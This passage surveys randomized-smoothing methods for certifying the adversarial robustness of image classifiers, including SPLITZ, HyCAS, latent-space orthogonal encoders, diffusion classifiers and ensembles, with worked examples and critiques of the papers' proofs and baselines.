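In 2025, Delattre and colleagues proposed a class partitioning method that needs far fewer bounds. It draws 100 noisy copies and uses the votes to group the classes. The winner and the runner-up each form their own group, and all the other classes start in a third. As long as this third group has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves the class with the most votes out of it and into a separate group. It then draws fresh copies and computes a bound for each group. A group's probability is at least as high as that of any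 class in it, so an upper bound for the group also holds for every class in it.

Suppose the first 100 copies of an image give 45 votes for "cat", 20 for "dog", 12 for "fox", 10 for "wolf" and 13 scattered over other classes. The third group starts with 35 votes, more than "dog" has. Moving "fox" out leaves 23, still more than "dog" has, and moving "wolf" out leaves 13, so the method stops with five groups. If 10,000 fresh copies have the same shares, the certified radius is $0.31\sigma$, compared with $0.29\sigma$ for 1,000 separate bounds and $0.36\sigma$ for exact probabilities. The one-class form certifies nothing here, so most of the benefit comes from using the two-class form rather than from grouping the classes.

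Delattre and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with a residual network trained on noisy images. The method typically needed three to five groups. Its certified accuracy stayed close to the better of the one-class form and the full correction, and was higher than both at some intermediate settings. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the full correction involves only ten classes.

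Delattre and colleagues also claim that two earlier papers divided the failure probability $\alpha$ incorrectly. The first is Voráček and Hein (2023), *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, which derives larger L1 radii by using the constraint that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The second is Voráček (2024), *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that allowing $\alpha/2$ per bound is too much when there are more than two classes, and they give a multinomial example in which the confidence intervals fail with probability greater than $\alpha$.

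The radius requires only a valid lower bound for the top class A and a valid upper bound for its most probable rival, whereas the intervals in the example must all hold at once. The first sample determines A, so the rival B with the highest true probability does not depend on the second sample. B's upper bound is too low with probability at most $\alpha/2$. The largest upper bound among the rivals is at least as high as B's, so it is also below B's true probability with probability at most $\alpha/2$. A's lower bound is too high with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the total failure probability is at most $\alpha$, whatever the number of classes.

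An allowance of $\alpha/2$ is therefore enough for a procedure that fixes the top class in advance and uses the largest upper bound among its rivals. It is not enough if the procedure picks a runner-up on the first sample and bounds only that class, because the runner-up among 100 copies may not be the strongest rival. In the cat example, the radius is $0.314\sigma$ with $\alpha/2$ and $0.310\sigma$ with five groups, so the choice hardly matters. The criticism doesn't affect Voráček's main results because they use the one-class form, which needs only one bound.

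The printed algorithm for LVM-RS uses the full $\alpha$ for every class. If it picked the predicted class on the first sample, the same reasoning would show that the total failure probability is at most $2\alpha$, or 0.002 in the experiments. It picks the class on the second sample instead, so this argument doesn't cover it.

Estimating the margin directly also avoids many bounds. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, subtracts the highest rival score from the top class's score on each noisy copy and bounds the average of these differences. This is safe for the linear radius because the average of the highest rival scores is at least as high as any single rival's average score. The bound can be loose if different rivals lead on different copies.

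### Fewer samples for the same guarantee

A fixed sample of 100,000 copies is often unnecessary. Voráček calculates that if the true probability of a class is 0.5, a test of whether it exceeds 0.4 gives the wrong answer with probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ using 1,000 copies. But a user cannot simply draw more copies if the certificate fails, because each extra test adds another chance of error.

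Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid after every sample. One construction uses an imaginary bet on whether the next noisy copy will receive class A. Each candidate value of $p_A$ has its own bet, with odds that are fair if the candidate is correct. If so, the stake has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ times its initial size. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the procedure rejects a candidate once its stake has grown a thousandfold, and the remaining candidates form the interval. Sampling stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the probability required for the chosen radius.

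On CIFAR-10, Voráček compared this method with the stepwise procedure from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), which tries successively larger samples and divides $\alpha$ equally among the attempts. That paper also reduces the variance by averaging several models. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image is certifiable at a given radius.

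| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise sampling | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

These savings apply only when the user has chosen a radius in advance. Computing certified accuracy at many radii, or the ACR, still takes a large sample for inputs with high class probabilities. For a fixed sample size, Voráček improves the Clopper–Pearson bound by adding a random number to the calculation, which makes the bound's failure probability exactly $\alpha$ instead of at most $\alpha$. The improvement is small when the sample is large. If all 100,000 copies agree and the random number takes its middle value, the radius rises from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.84\sigma$.

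Other methods try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) points out that early stopping, and methods that reuse samples across related classifiers, still run the base model on noisy inputs at test time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculates how noise passes through it. It reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. It is unclear how accurate the approximation is at the noisy inputs. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, a typical noisy copy lies about 28 units from the original image in L2 distance, and a linear approximation at the image guarantees a radius only if its error at that distance has a proven bound.

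## Models that combine a Lipschitz-bounded part with smoothing

Layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds are tight for a layer or two and useless for a hundred, while the smoothing guarantee is the same at any depth. This suggests bounding the first few layers and smoothing the rest. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, cut a network into a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$, and add Gaussian noise to the features that pass between them instead of to the image. The predicted class is the one that $f_2$ returns most often:

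$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f_2(f_1(x) + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cutting before the first layer gives ordinary smoothing.

### The radius of a split network

Let $R_z$ be the usual probit radius of the smoothed second part at the features $f_1(x)$. It guarantees the prediction against changes to the features, but an attacker changes the image. To translate one into the other, let $L(\gamma)$ be a local Lipschitz constant of the first part, so that every perturbation $\delta$ no longer than $\gamma$ moves the features by at most $L(\gamma)\|\delta\|_2$. The split network then has certified radius

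$$R = \max_{\gamma \ge 0}\, \min\left\{\frac{R_z}{L(\gamma)},\; \gamma\right\}.$$

To prove this, fix any $\gamma$ and take a perturbation $\delta$ shorter than both $\gamma$ and $R_z/L(\gamma)$. The first limit ensures that the local Lipschitz constant applies, so the features move by at most $L(\gamma)\|\delta\|_2$. The second ensures that this movement is less than $R_z$, so the smoothed second part returns the same class. The argument works for every $\gamma$, so we may use whichever gives the largest radius. Increasing $\gamma$ raises the first limit but can only lower the second, since $L(\gamma)$ never decreases as $\gamma$ grows.

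The Lipschitz bound adds no chance of error, so the failure probability $\alpha$ is the same as in ordinary smoothing.

### Clipped activations and a worked example

A local bound improves on a global one only if the first part is less sensitive near some inputs than others. Zhong and Tandon use a technique that Huang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. They cap ReLU at 1, so it returns 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. For a given ball around the image, interval arithmetic gives lower and upper limits on each unit's input. If that input stays below 0 or above 1 throughout the ball, the unit's output is constant, so we can delete its row and column from the neighbouring weight matrices before computing their spectral norms. The product of these norms is a valid $L(\gamma)$.

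Zhong and Tandon illustrate the bound with a network that multiplies three inputs by 2, 2 and 1, clips the results and adds them. For inputs within 0.1 of $(1, -1, 0)$, the values before clipping lie in $[1.8, 2.2]$, $[-2.2, -1.8]$ and $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Only the third can change the output, so the local constant is 1. The global product is $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$, though they give it as 4.

Suppose this network is the first part of a split classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$. Then $R_z$ is 0.34 if the second part returns the top class for 75% of the noisy copies, and 1.16 if it does so for 99%. The first unit stops being constant when the ball's radius exceeds 0.5, and the second when it exceeds 1.

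| Size of the ball γ | Units that can change | L(γ) | Best radius, 75% | Best radius, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | third | 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 1 | first and third | 2.83 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| above 1 | all three | 3.46 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

With 75% of the copies, the certified radius is 0.34, more than three times what the global constant gives. With 99%, it is 0.50, only about 50% more than the global constant gives, because the first unit would become active in a larger ball. Local bounds help most at small radii, since few units stay constant across a large ball.

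Zhong and Tandon offer two ways to find the best $\gamma$. The first is a binary search for the point where the two terms are equal. In the 99% case no such point exists, because $L(\gamma)$ jumps at 0.5, but the search still converges to the jump, and the ball just below it gives the right answer. The second method takes less computation. It starts from the average local constant over many images, computes a trial ball from it, bounds $L$ over that ball and divides again using the new bound. The final ball may be larger than the trial ball, so the printed algorithm recomputes the bound for the final ball and returns the smaller of the two terms. On ten CIFAR-10 images, Zhong and Tandon saw both the radius and the local constant level off as the ball grew, and they concluded that one step was enough.

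### Training and certification

The training loss has a term for each part of the network:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\big(\text{classification loss of } f_2 \text{ on noisy features}\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(\text{average of } \max\{\theta,\, L(\gamma)\}\big).$$

The second term lowers the local Lipschitz constant at each training image, but only until it reaches a threshold $\theta$, which was 0.5 in the experiments. It stops there because a first part that barely responds to the image also loses the information needed to classify it. The weight $\lambda$ started between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the data set, and fell during training.

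Certification follows the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, except that the first part runs only once per image and the second part classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the resulting features (10,000 on ImageNet). The last step, once $R_z$ is known, is to search for $\gamma$.

In all the image experiments, the first part was a single convolutional layer with its clipped activation. The rest was an ordinary residual network, with 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, Zhong and Tandon removed the normalization layer after the first convolution because it rescales the channels, which would have loosened the bound.

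Splitting the model saves little computation when only one layer runs outside the loop over noise samples. Certification took 50.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 83.1 seconds for an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA P100.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares certified accuracies, each at the best noise level reported in the method's own paper. The third row gives the best result among the listed rivals trained without extra data. The best rival varies with the radius and is usually an ensemble. The diffusion-denoised model is from Carlini and colleagues and was fine-tuned for the CIFAR-10 results. Its denoiser used extra data.

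| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Orthogonal layer plus smoothing | 63.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% | 19.2% | 38.0% | 28.4% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Best rival without extra data | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
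| Diffusion-denoised model | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| SPLITZ | 71.3% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 38.6% | 31.2% | 23.9% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, SPLITZ nearly doubles the accuracy of smoothing alone and beats the best other listed method by 3.4 points. The diffusion-denoised model does better at radii of 0.25 and 0.5. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, SPLITZ leads by 0.7 points, which is seven of the 1,000 images Zhong and Tandon certified and less than the standard error of a single entry, about 1.3 points. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, SPLITZ is 11 points behind the diffusion-denoised model and slightly behind the best ensemble.

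On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, SPLITZ likewise has an advantage only at large radii. At radius 1.5 it has 80.2%, below the best rival's 83.3%, but at radius 2.0 it leads with 62.3% to the rival's 48.3%.

Zhong and Tandon suggest adding a diffusion denoiser to SPLITZ. It would go just after the noise, which SPLITZ adds to features. Off-the-shelf denoisers are trained to clean images, so they would not fit there. Each network's first part would need a denoiser trained on its features.

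### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

The gains depend on the ratio $\sigma/L$, the noise level measured in distances between images, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the first part. A small $L$, to which Zhong and Tandon attribute the gains, therefore can't be the whole explanation. For example, suppose the first part is linear, $f_1(x) = Wx$, and $W$ has spectral norm $L$. If we divide both $W$ and $\sigma$ by ten and have the second part first multiply its input by ten, the classifier gives exactly the same answers. Both $L$ and $R_z$ are ten times smaller, so the certified radius is unchanged.

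For a linear first part with a global constant, one can go further and show that the split gives nothing that ordinary smoothing doesn't. Write the feature noise as a sum of two independent pieces,

$$\varepsilon = Wu + v, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (\sigma/L)^2 I\big), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \sigma^2 I - (\sigma/L)^2\, WW^\top\big).$$

The second covariance is legitimate because no direction of $WW^\top$ exceeds $L^2$. The noisy features are then

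$$Wx + \varepsilon = W(x+u) + v.$$

This is ordinary smoothing of the image at noise level $\sigma/L$, applied to a base classifier that adds further noise $v$. The smoothing theorem allows a random base classifier and gives a radius of $\sigma/L$ times the probit of $p_A$, which equals the split radius. The extra noise can only make the second part's task harder.

Any gain from SPLITZ must therefore come from the clipped activation, the local bound, or training. Clipping makes the first part nonlinear, so the decomposition no longer applies. It also fixes a scale by keeping every feature between 0 and 1, so the rescaling argument works only if the upper limit scales with the weights.

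The scaling argument also weakens one of Zhong and Tandon's motivations. They measured the Lipschitz constant of each layer in several pretrained networks and found that later layers often have larger ones, which they took as a reason to treat the two halves differently. But in a network with ReLU activations, halving the weights and bias of one layer and doubling the weights of the next leaves every output unchanged. A single layer's constant is therefore weak evidence of where a network is fragile. This problem does not affect their other observation, that the local bound for the same layers differs from image to image.

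### Comparing methods at the same noise level

If the certified radius depends on $\sigma/L$, two methods with the same $\sigma$ may have quite different effective noise levels. On MNIST at $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, Zhong and Tandon report an average certified radius of 2.059 for SPLITZ and 1.697 for the best competing method listed. Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify any image beyond $3.81 \times 0.5$, or about 1.9, so no competing method could have reached 2.059 at that $\sigma$, however good its network. SPLITZ can because its first part has $L = 0.5$, which raises the effective noise level to 1.0 and doubles the limit to about 3.8.

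Comparing the methods at their best noise levels is fairer. The table lists each method's ACR at $\sigma = 0.5$ and the higher of its ACRs at $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.0$.

| Data set | SPLITZ, σ = 0.5 | Best rival, σ = 0.5 | SPLITZ, best σ | Best rival, best σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.059 | 1.697 | 2.104 | 1.823 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.737 | 0.979 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet | 0.968 | 0.846 | 1.282 | 1.047 |

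The lead shrinks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and grows on ImageNet, but it remains in every case. The same caution applies to the attack results. At $\sigma = 1$, under a standard suite of attacks with perturbations of norm 2.0, SPLITZ had 23.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.72% for ordinary smoothing, but the effective noise may have differed between the two models.

Even the best-σ comparison may favour SPLITZ on MNIST. The rivals' noise levels stop at 1.0, while SPLITZ at $\sigma = 0.75$ and $L = 0.5$ has an effective noise level $\sigma/L$ of 1.5. Its lead is large at radius 2.0 and beyond, where more noise should help most and the local bound should help least, so a rival trained at $\sigma = 1.5$ might close some of the gap. This explanation works less well on CIFAR-10, where ordinary smoothing certifies 22% of the images at radius 1.0 with both $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.0$,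 so more noise alone would not have raised it to SPLITZ's 43.2%.

Zhong and Tandon varied the threshold $\theta$ on MNIST with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.75. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 94.7% to 94.1% and raised it at radius 2.5 from 38.8% to 40.5%, as expected from a higher effective noise level. Lowering it further to 0.3 did not improve certified accuracy at any radius. These changes are small given that the threshold fell by a factor of more than two, so the actual Lipschitz constants probably did not fall in proportion.

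The position of the cut had a larger effect. On MNIST, again at $\sigma = 0.75$, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 62.3% with the cut after the first layer, 51.0% after the second and 49.4% after the third. Zhong and Tandon attribute this to the looser Lipschitz bound for a deeper first part. The drop at radius 0.5, from 94.1% to 89.7% and then 84.4%, is also consistent with that explanation.

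We can't yet tell how much of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the local certificate and how much from training that made the base classifier steadier. Testing ordinary smoothing at noise level $\sigma/L$, with the clipped layer inside the smoothed network and the same training schedule, would settle most of the question.

### Orthogonal layers before the noise

Zhong and Tandon built the baseline in the second row of the results table to test a simpler combination. They trained the first convolution to be orthogonal by adding a penalty to the loss, and smoothed everything after it. This baseline certified 19.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, compared with 22.0% for smoothing alone.

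The decomposition explains why there was no gain. If $W$ is a square orthogonal matrix, then $L = 1$, the extra noise $v$ vanishes, and the split classifier is ordinary smoothing after a rotation of the image. A first layer usually has more output channels than the image has colour channels, so $W$ is taller than it is wide. In that case, $v$ is noise in feature directions that no image uses. A perfect second part would be unaffected by this noise, but a trained one may not be. The penalty also constrains the first layer and makes $W$ only approximately orthogonal, so a valid certificate still has to divide by the layer's actual spectral norm.

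Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, proposed the same design three years before SPLITZ, but their goal was speed. Their first part, the encoder, covers several residual blocks and runs once per image. Only the layers after it run on all the noisy copies. Their certificate is $R_z/L$, where $L$ is a global Lipschitz constant.

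The encoder uses only layers that never increase distances. Its convolutions use the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$ into the orthogonal matrix $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$. Applying the transform in the Fourier domain, where a convolution splits into many small matrix products, keeps the inverse fast enough to compute. Each residual block takes a weighted average of its input and output, because their sum could double distances. GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups, replaces ReLU. Sorting preserves the length of a vector and of the gradients that flow back through it, whereas ReLU sets negative values to zero.

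The certificate only requires that the encoder never increase distances. Zeng and colleagues say that the encoder preserves all distances, but this is false with GroupSort, which maps both $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$.

On CIFAR-10, the time to certify one image fell from about 12 seconds to about 8. Zeng and colleagues report a performance loss of 5.93% for $\sigma = 0.25$, 5.50% for 0.5 and 1.50% for 1.0. They also anticipated the scaling argument, pointing out that an encoder with Lipschitz constant $L$ is equivalent to multiplying the image by $L$ and applying an encoder with constant 1, so changing the constant cannot improve the certificate. They go on to say that the second encoder can always be orthogonal, but this does not follow, because an encoder may stretch some directions by less than $L$.

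For this design, then, the Lipschitz part buys a third less computation and costs some accuracy. SPLITZ reverses the bargain.

### HyCAS: bounded layers with noise inside

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine Lipschitz bounds and smoothing in every layer. Their method, HyCAS, replaces each convolution in a standard network with three parallel streams. One is a convolution divided by an estimate of its spectral norm whenever the estimate exceeds 1. Another is a convolution with random weights, redrawn during use and normalized in the same way. The third removes the high frequencies of its input, which can contain small perturbations, then mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix and applies a normalized convolution.

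Each stream ends with what Dhar and colleagues call attention noise, a random mask $M$ with entries between 0 and 1. The mask multiplies the stream's features $h$, and the result is added back:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; h + M \odot h = (1+M)\odot h.$$

Every feature thus grows by a factor between 1 and 2. If the stream has Lipschitz constant 1 before the mask, its constant is at most 2 afterwards. A weighted average with separate weights for each channel then combines the three streams.

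Dhar and colleagues conclude that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 for every draw of the internal noise. Averaging the raw class scores over the draws preserves this bound, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes each score by at most $2\|\delta\|_2$ and the gap between two scores by at most $4\|\delta\|_2$. The certified radius is therefore a quarter of the margin between the average scores. Under the same assumption, the $\sqrt2\,L$ rule of Tsuzuku and colleagues could increase the radius by 41%, to the margin divided by 2.83.

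The table compares their certified accuracies with those of SPLITZ, again at each method's best noise level. Adaptive smoothing, which adds noise in several steps that depend on the input, is the strongest baseline.

| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone, as in Dhar et al. | 43.4% | 23.2% | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
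| Adaptive smoothing, as in Dhar et al. | 51.4% | 31.8% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 39.1% | 30.6% | 22.4% |
| HyCAS | 56.7% | 36.8% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 41.1% | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| SPLITZ | 63.2% | 43.2% | – | – | 43.2% | 38.6% | 31.2% |

HyCAS beats every baseline that Dhar and colleagues list, but SPLITZ's results are higher wherever both report one. HyCAS's largest gain is on chest X-rays, where its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 41.4%, compared with 34.1% for adaptive smoothing.

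Some of the baselines in Zhong and Tandon's table are doubtful. The table gives ordinary smoothing 37% on ImageNet at radius 1.0 and 29% at 1.5. Dhar and colleagues report zero at those radii and almost the same numbers, 36.8% and 28.7%, at 0.5 and 0.75, so Zhong and Tandon's figures are probably in the wrong columns. Their table also gives adaptive smoothing 30.9% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 with $\sigma = 0.25$, although the standard smoothing radius cannot exceed 0.95 at that noise level with 100,000 noisy copies.

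### Which certificate the HyCAS tables use

The paper describes two certificates for the same network. The first is the ordinary smoothing radius, with noise on the image, and the second is the margin divided by 4, with noise only inside the network. The printed algorithm computes both and returns the larger, but the notes on the experimental setup describe only the margin radius. According to those notes, image noise of level $\sigma$ was used only in training.

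With $\sigma = 0.25$, HyCAS certifies 36.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 and 8.5% at radius 2.0. The smoothing certificate cannot exceed a radius of 0.95, so both results must come from the margin certificate. The results at smaller radii could come from either. If the program did return the larger of the two radii, it would have the same problem as LVM-RS, because the two certificates belong to different classifiers and the choice between them might change inside the certified ball.

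The results beyond 0.95 therefore depend entirely on the network's Lipschitz constant being at most 2. The printed proof doesn't establish this bound, for several reasons.

Fusing the streams can raise the Lipschitz constant. Suppose each of the three streams carries the same input change to a different channel, and the fusion takes each channel from the stream that carries the change there. The fused change is then $\sqrt3$ times as long as any single stream's. Dhar and colleagues bound the change in each channel separately and take the maximum, which does not bound the length of the whole vector. Their claim would hold if the three weights were the same in every channel. The block also applies another mask after the fusion, which can raise the constant by a further factor of up to 2 that the theorem omits.

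Stacking blocks multiplies their Lipschitz constants, so ten blocks with constant 2 have a product of 1,024. An appendix scales down the last layer until the product is 2, which is valid but shrinks the margins by the same factor. With ten blocks that factor is 512, so an original margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.005. In a 110-layer network, certifying a radius of 1.0 or 2.0 would require the typical stretch in every layer to be close to the worst case.

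The mask may also depend on the features. The bound of 2 for $(1+M)\odot h$ needs $M$ to be independent of $h$. Dhar and colleagues say that it is, but in their appendix they compute the mask by passing the features through small layers and a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and adding noise. A change in the features then changes the mask. For example, suppose a single feature $h$ has value 10 and the mask is the sigmoid of $h - 10$. The mask is then 0.5 and its slope is 0.25, so the output $h + Mh$ has slope $1 + 0.5 + 10 \times 0.25 = 4$, which exceeds the bound of 2.

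Two smaller assumptions concern estimation. Dhar and colleagues estimate the spectral norm of the random convolutions with two steps of an iterative method and average the results over a batch, but such estimates approach the true value from below. They also estimate the average class scores by sampling the internal noise, which requires a confidence bound for scores that, unlike votes, have no fixed range.

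The certified accuracies may still be correct for the trained networks, whose true Lipschitz constants may be small, but these problems mean that they are not yet certificates. The ablation has a related weakness. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 starts at 32.4% with ordinary smoothing and rises to 44.3% as the streams and masks are added, a gain that Dhar and colleagues attribute to the architecture alone. But the 32.4% was computed with the smoothing certificate, so if the later rows use the margin, part of the gain comes from the change of certificate.

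HyCAS is also designed to be accurate under actual attacks. On the chest X-rays, its accuracy was 86.9% under a standard attack suite that may change each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 84.5% for the best baseline. However, Dhar and colleagues held one draw of the internal noise fixed while constructing each attack. They note that attackers have often defeated randomized defences by averaging over the noise, so an attack that does this would be a better test.

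The three streams make the network about 15 times slower. One pass takes 5.14 milliseconds instead of 0.33 on a CIFAR-10 image, and 68.3 instead of 4.62 on an ImageNet image. At those speeds, 100,000 passes would take nearly nine minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and almost two hours for an ImageNet image.

### Diffusion classifiers

In SPLITZ and HyCAS, the designer has to constrain the weights to get a Lipschitz bound. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) studies diffusion classifiers, which have a Lipschitz bound without any such constraint. A diffusion classifier uses a diffusion model to classify images rather than generate them. For each class, it adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove the noise as if the image belonged to that class, and measures the error. It averages the error over many draws and levels of noise, then picks the class with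 the smallest average. Each average gives a lower bound on the likelihood of the image under that class, and the classifier uses this bound in place of the likelihood itself.

The classifier itself averages over noise, which limits the slope of its scores in the same way as smoothing does. Suppose the pixels of both the image and the denoised output lie between 0 and 1, so that the squared error of an image with $d$ pixel values is between 0 and $d$. For a fixed target image, the average of this error over noise of level $\sigma$ changes at a rate of at most $0.40\,d/\sigma$, by the half-space argument, however steep the denoiser is. The image is also the target of the comparison, which adds a term to the rate of change, but in the gap between two classes' scores most of that term cancels and at most $2\sqrt d$ remains.

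This simple bound is finite but very loose. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$ and a single noise level of 1, the bound allows the gap between two classes to change at a rate of up to about 2,560. If the squared error of the correct class is 1 lower than that of the closest competing class, the certified radius is 0.0004. A sharper analysis of the denoiser can improve on this, but a Lipschitz constant derived only from the range of the errors does not give a useful certificate.

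*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* therefore also combines the model with ordinary smoothing. Smoothing needs a base classifier that works on noisy images, but a standard diffusion classifier compares the likelihoods of clean ones. The paper derives lower bounds on the likelihoods of images with any given level of noise, so the same model can classify them directly. It reports that this combination gives a tighter certified radius, along with substantial improvements in certified robustness and computing time.

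Unlike the SPLITZ radius, which contains both the noise level and a Lipschitz constant, the radius here is the standard probit radius, with no constant from the base model. The internal averaging can still increase the radius, because scores that vary slowly tend to agree across noisy copies, which raises $p_A$. The resulting certificate is probabilistic.

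## Smoothing ensembles and mixtures of models

Averaging several networks into an ensemble before smoothing, like imposing a Lipschitz bound, can make a base classifier's predictions more consistent across noisy copies of an input. Horváth, Müller and colleagues develop this idea in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. Their base classifier averages the raw class scores of $k$ networks that differ only in their random seeds, then predicts the class with the highest average. The smoothing certificate applies unchanged.

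### Why averaged scores are steadier under noise

Fix an image, and consider how far class A leads its closest rival in raw score. Over noisy copies of the image, suppose this lead has variance $v$ in every network and correlation $\zeta$ between any two networks. The average of $k$ leads contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(kv + k(k-1)\,\zeta v\Big) = \frac{1+(k-1)\zeta}{k}\,v.$$

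For ten networks with correlation 0.5, the ensemble's variance is 55% of a single network's. It would be 10% if the networks were independent. Adding networks can never reduce the variance below $\zeta v$. Whatever the correlation, the first $k$ networks achieve a share $1 - 1/k$ of the possible reduction, so three achieve two-thirds of it and ten achieve 90%.

If class A's lead over its rival is roughly Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, class A wins on a fraction $\Phi(m/s)$ of the noisy copies, and the two-class radius is $\sigma m/s$. Averaging networks with the same mean lead keeps $m$ the same but reduces the variance to 0.55 of its original value. This multiplies $s$ by $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$, so the radius grows by 35%. A class that won on 75% of the copies now wins on 82%, and its radius rises from $0.67\sigma$ to $0.91\sigma$. If the mean lead is negative, the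 ensemble picks the wrong class on more of the copies than a single network does.

The networks have to be combined before the vote. If each network votes first and we average the votes, A's score is the average of the separate probabilities, which is still 75%, because averaging over networks and averaging over noise are both linear and can be done in either order. Combining the networks first produces a gain only because choosing the highest class, which is not linear, then comes between the two averages.

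This variance differs from the sampling error of the certification procedure. Increasing the number of noisy copies improves the estimate of $p_A$ but does not change $p_A$ itself, whereas using an ensemble can. The table continues the example with $\alpha = 0.001$, assuming that the observed share of votes equals the true probability.

| Base classifier | Noisy copies | Network evaluations | Certified radius | Radius from the exact probability |
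|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.54σ | 0.67σ |
| One network | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.63σ | 0.67σ |
| Average of ten | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.77σ | 0.91σ |

For the same computation, an ensemble increases the certified radius far more than a larger sample does. Horváth and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model of this kind to 50 small networks at one CIFAR-10 image, starting from 1,000 noisy copies. Going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many copies for one network raised it by 28%. But the larger sample helps more on images where a single network is already almost always right, because 1,000 copies limit the radius to $2.46\sigma$ and an ensemble doesn't raise that limit.

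Their model also includes the variation between training runs. Averaging reduces it in the same way, but with a different effect on the certificate. The trained networks' scores on the clean image are fixed, so averaging only moves the lead towards its typical value over random seeds. This helps on images where a particular network's lead was below that value and hurts where it was above.

### Gains and costs of plain ensembles

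Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles of ten 110-layer networks on 500 CIFAR-10 test images at $\sigma = 0.5$, and ensembles of three 50-layer networks on 500 ImageNet test images at $\sigma = 1.0$. Consistency training penalizes a network when its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image. Adversarial training here refers to the method of Salman and colleagues.

| Data set | Training | ACR, one network | ACR, ensemble | Gain |
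|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

The ensemble helps most when its members were trained only with noise. Consistency training also makes a network steadier under noise, so it probably removes some of the variance that averaging would remove. One consistency-trained network has a higher ACR on CIFAR-10 than an ensemble of ten networks trained only with noise. At radius 1.0, the ensemble raised certified accuracy from 22.0% to 29.8% with noise-only training, but only from 36.0% to 38.6% (13 more images) with consistency training.

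An ensemble of ten networks needs a million network evaluations to certify one image with 100,000 noisy copies. Ensembles of three to five networks achieved most of the gain, as the formula predicts. Three 20-layer networks trained with noise beat one 110-layer network, even though together they have less than half as many parameters.

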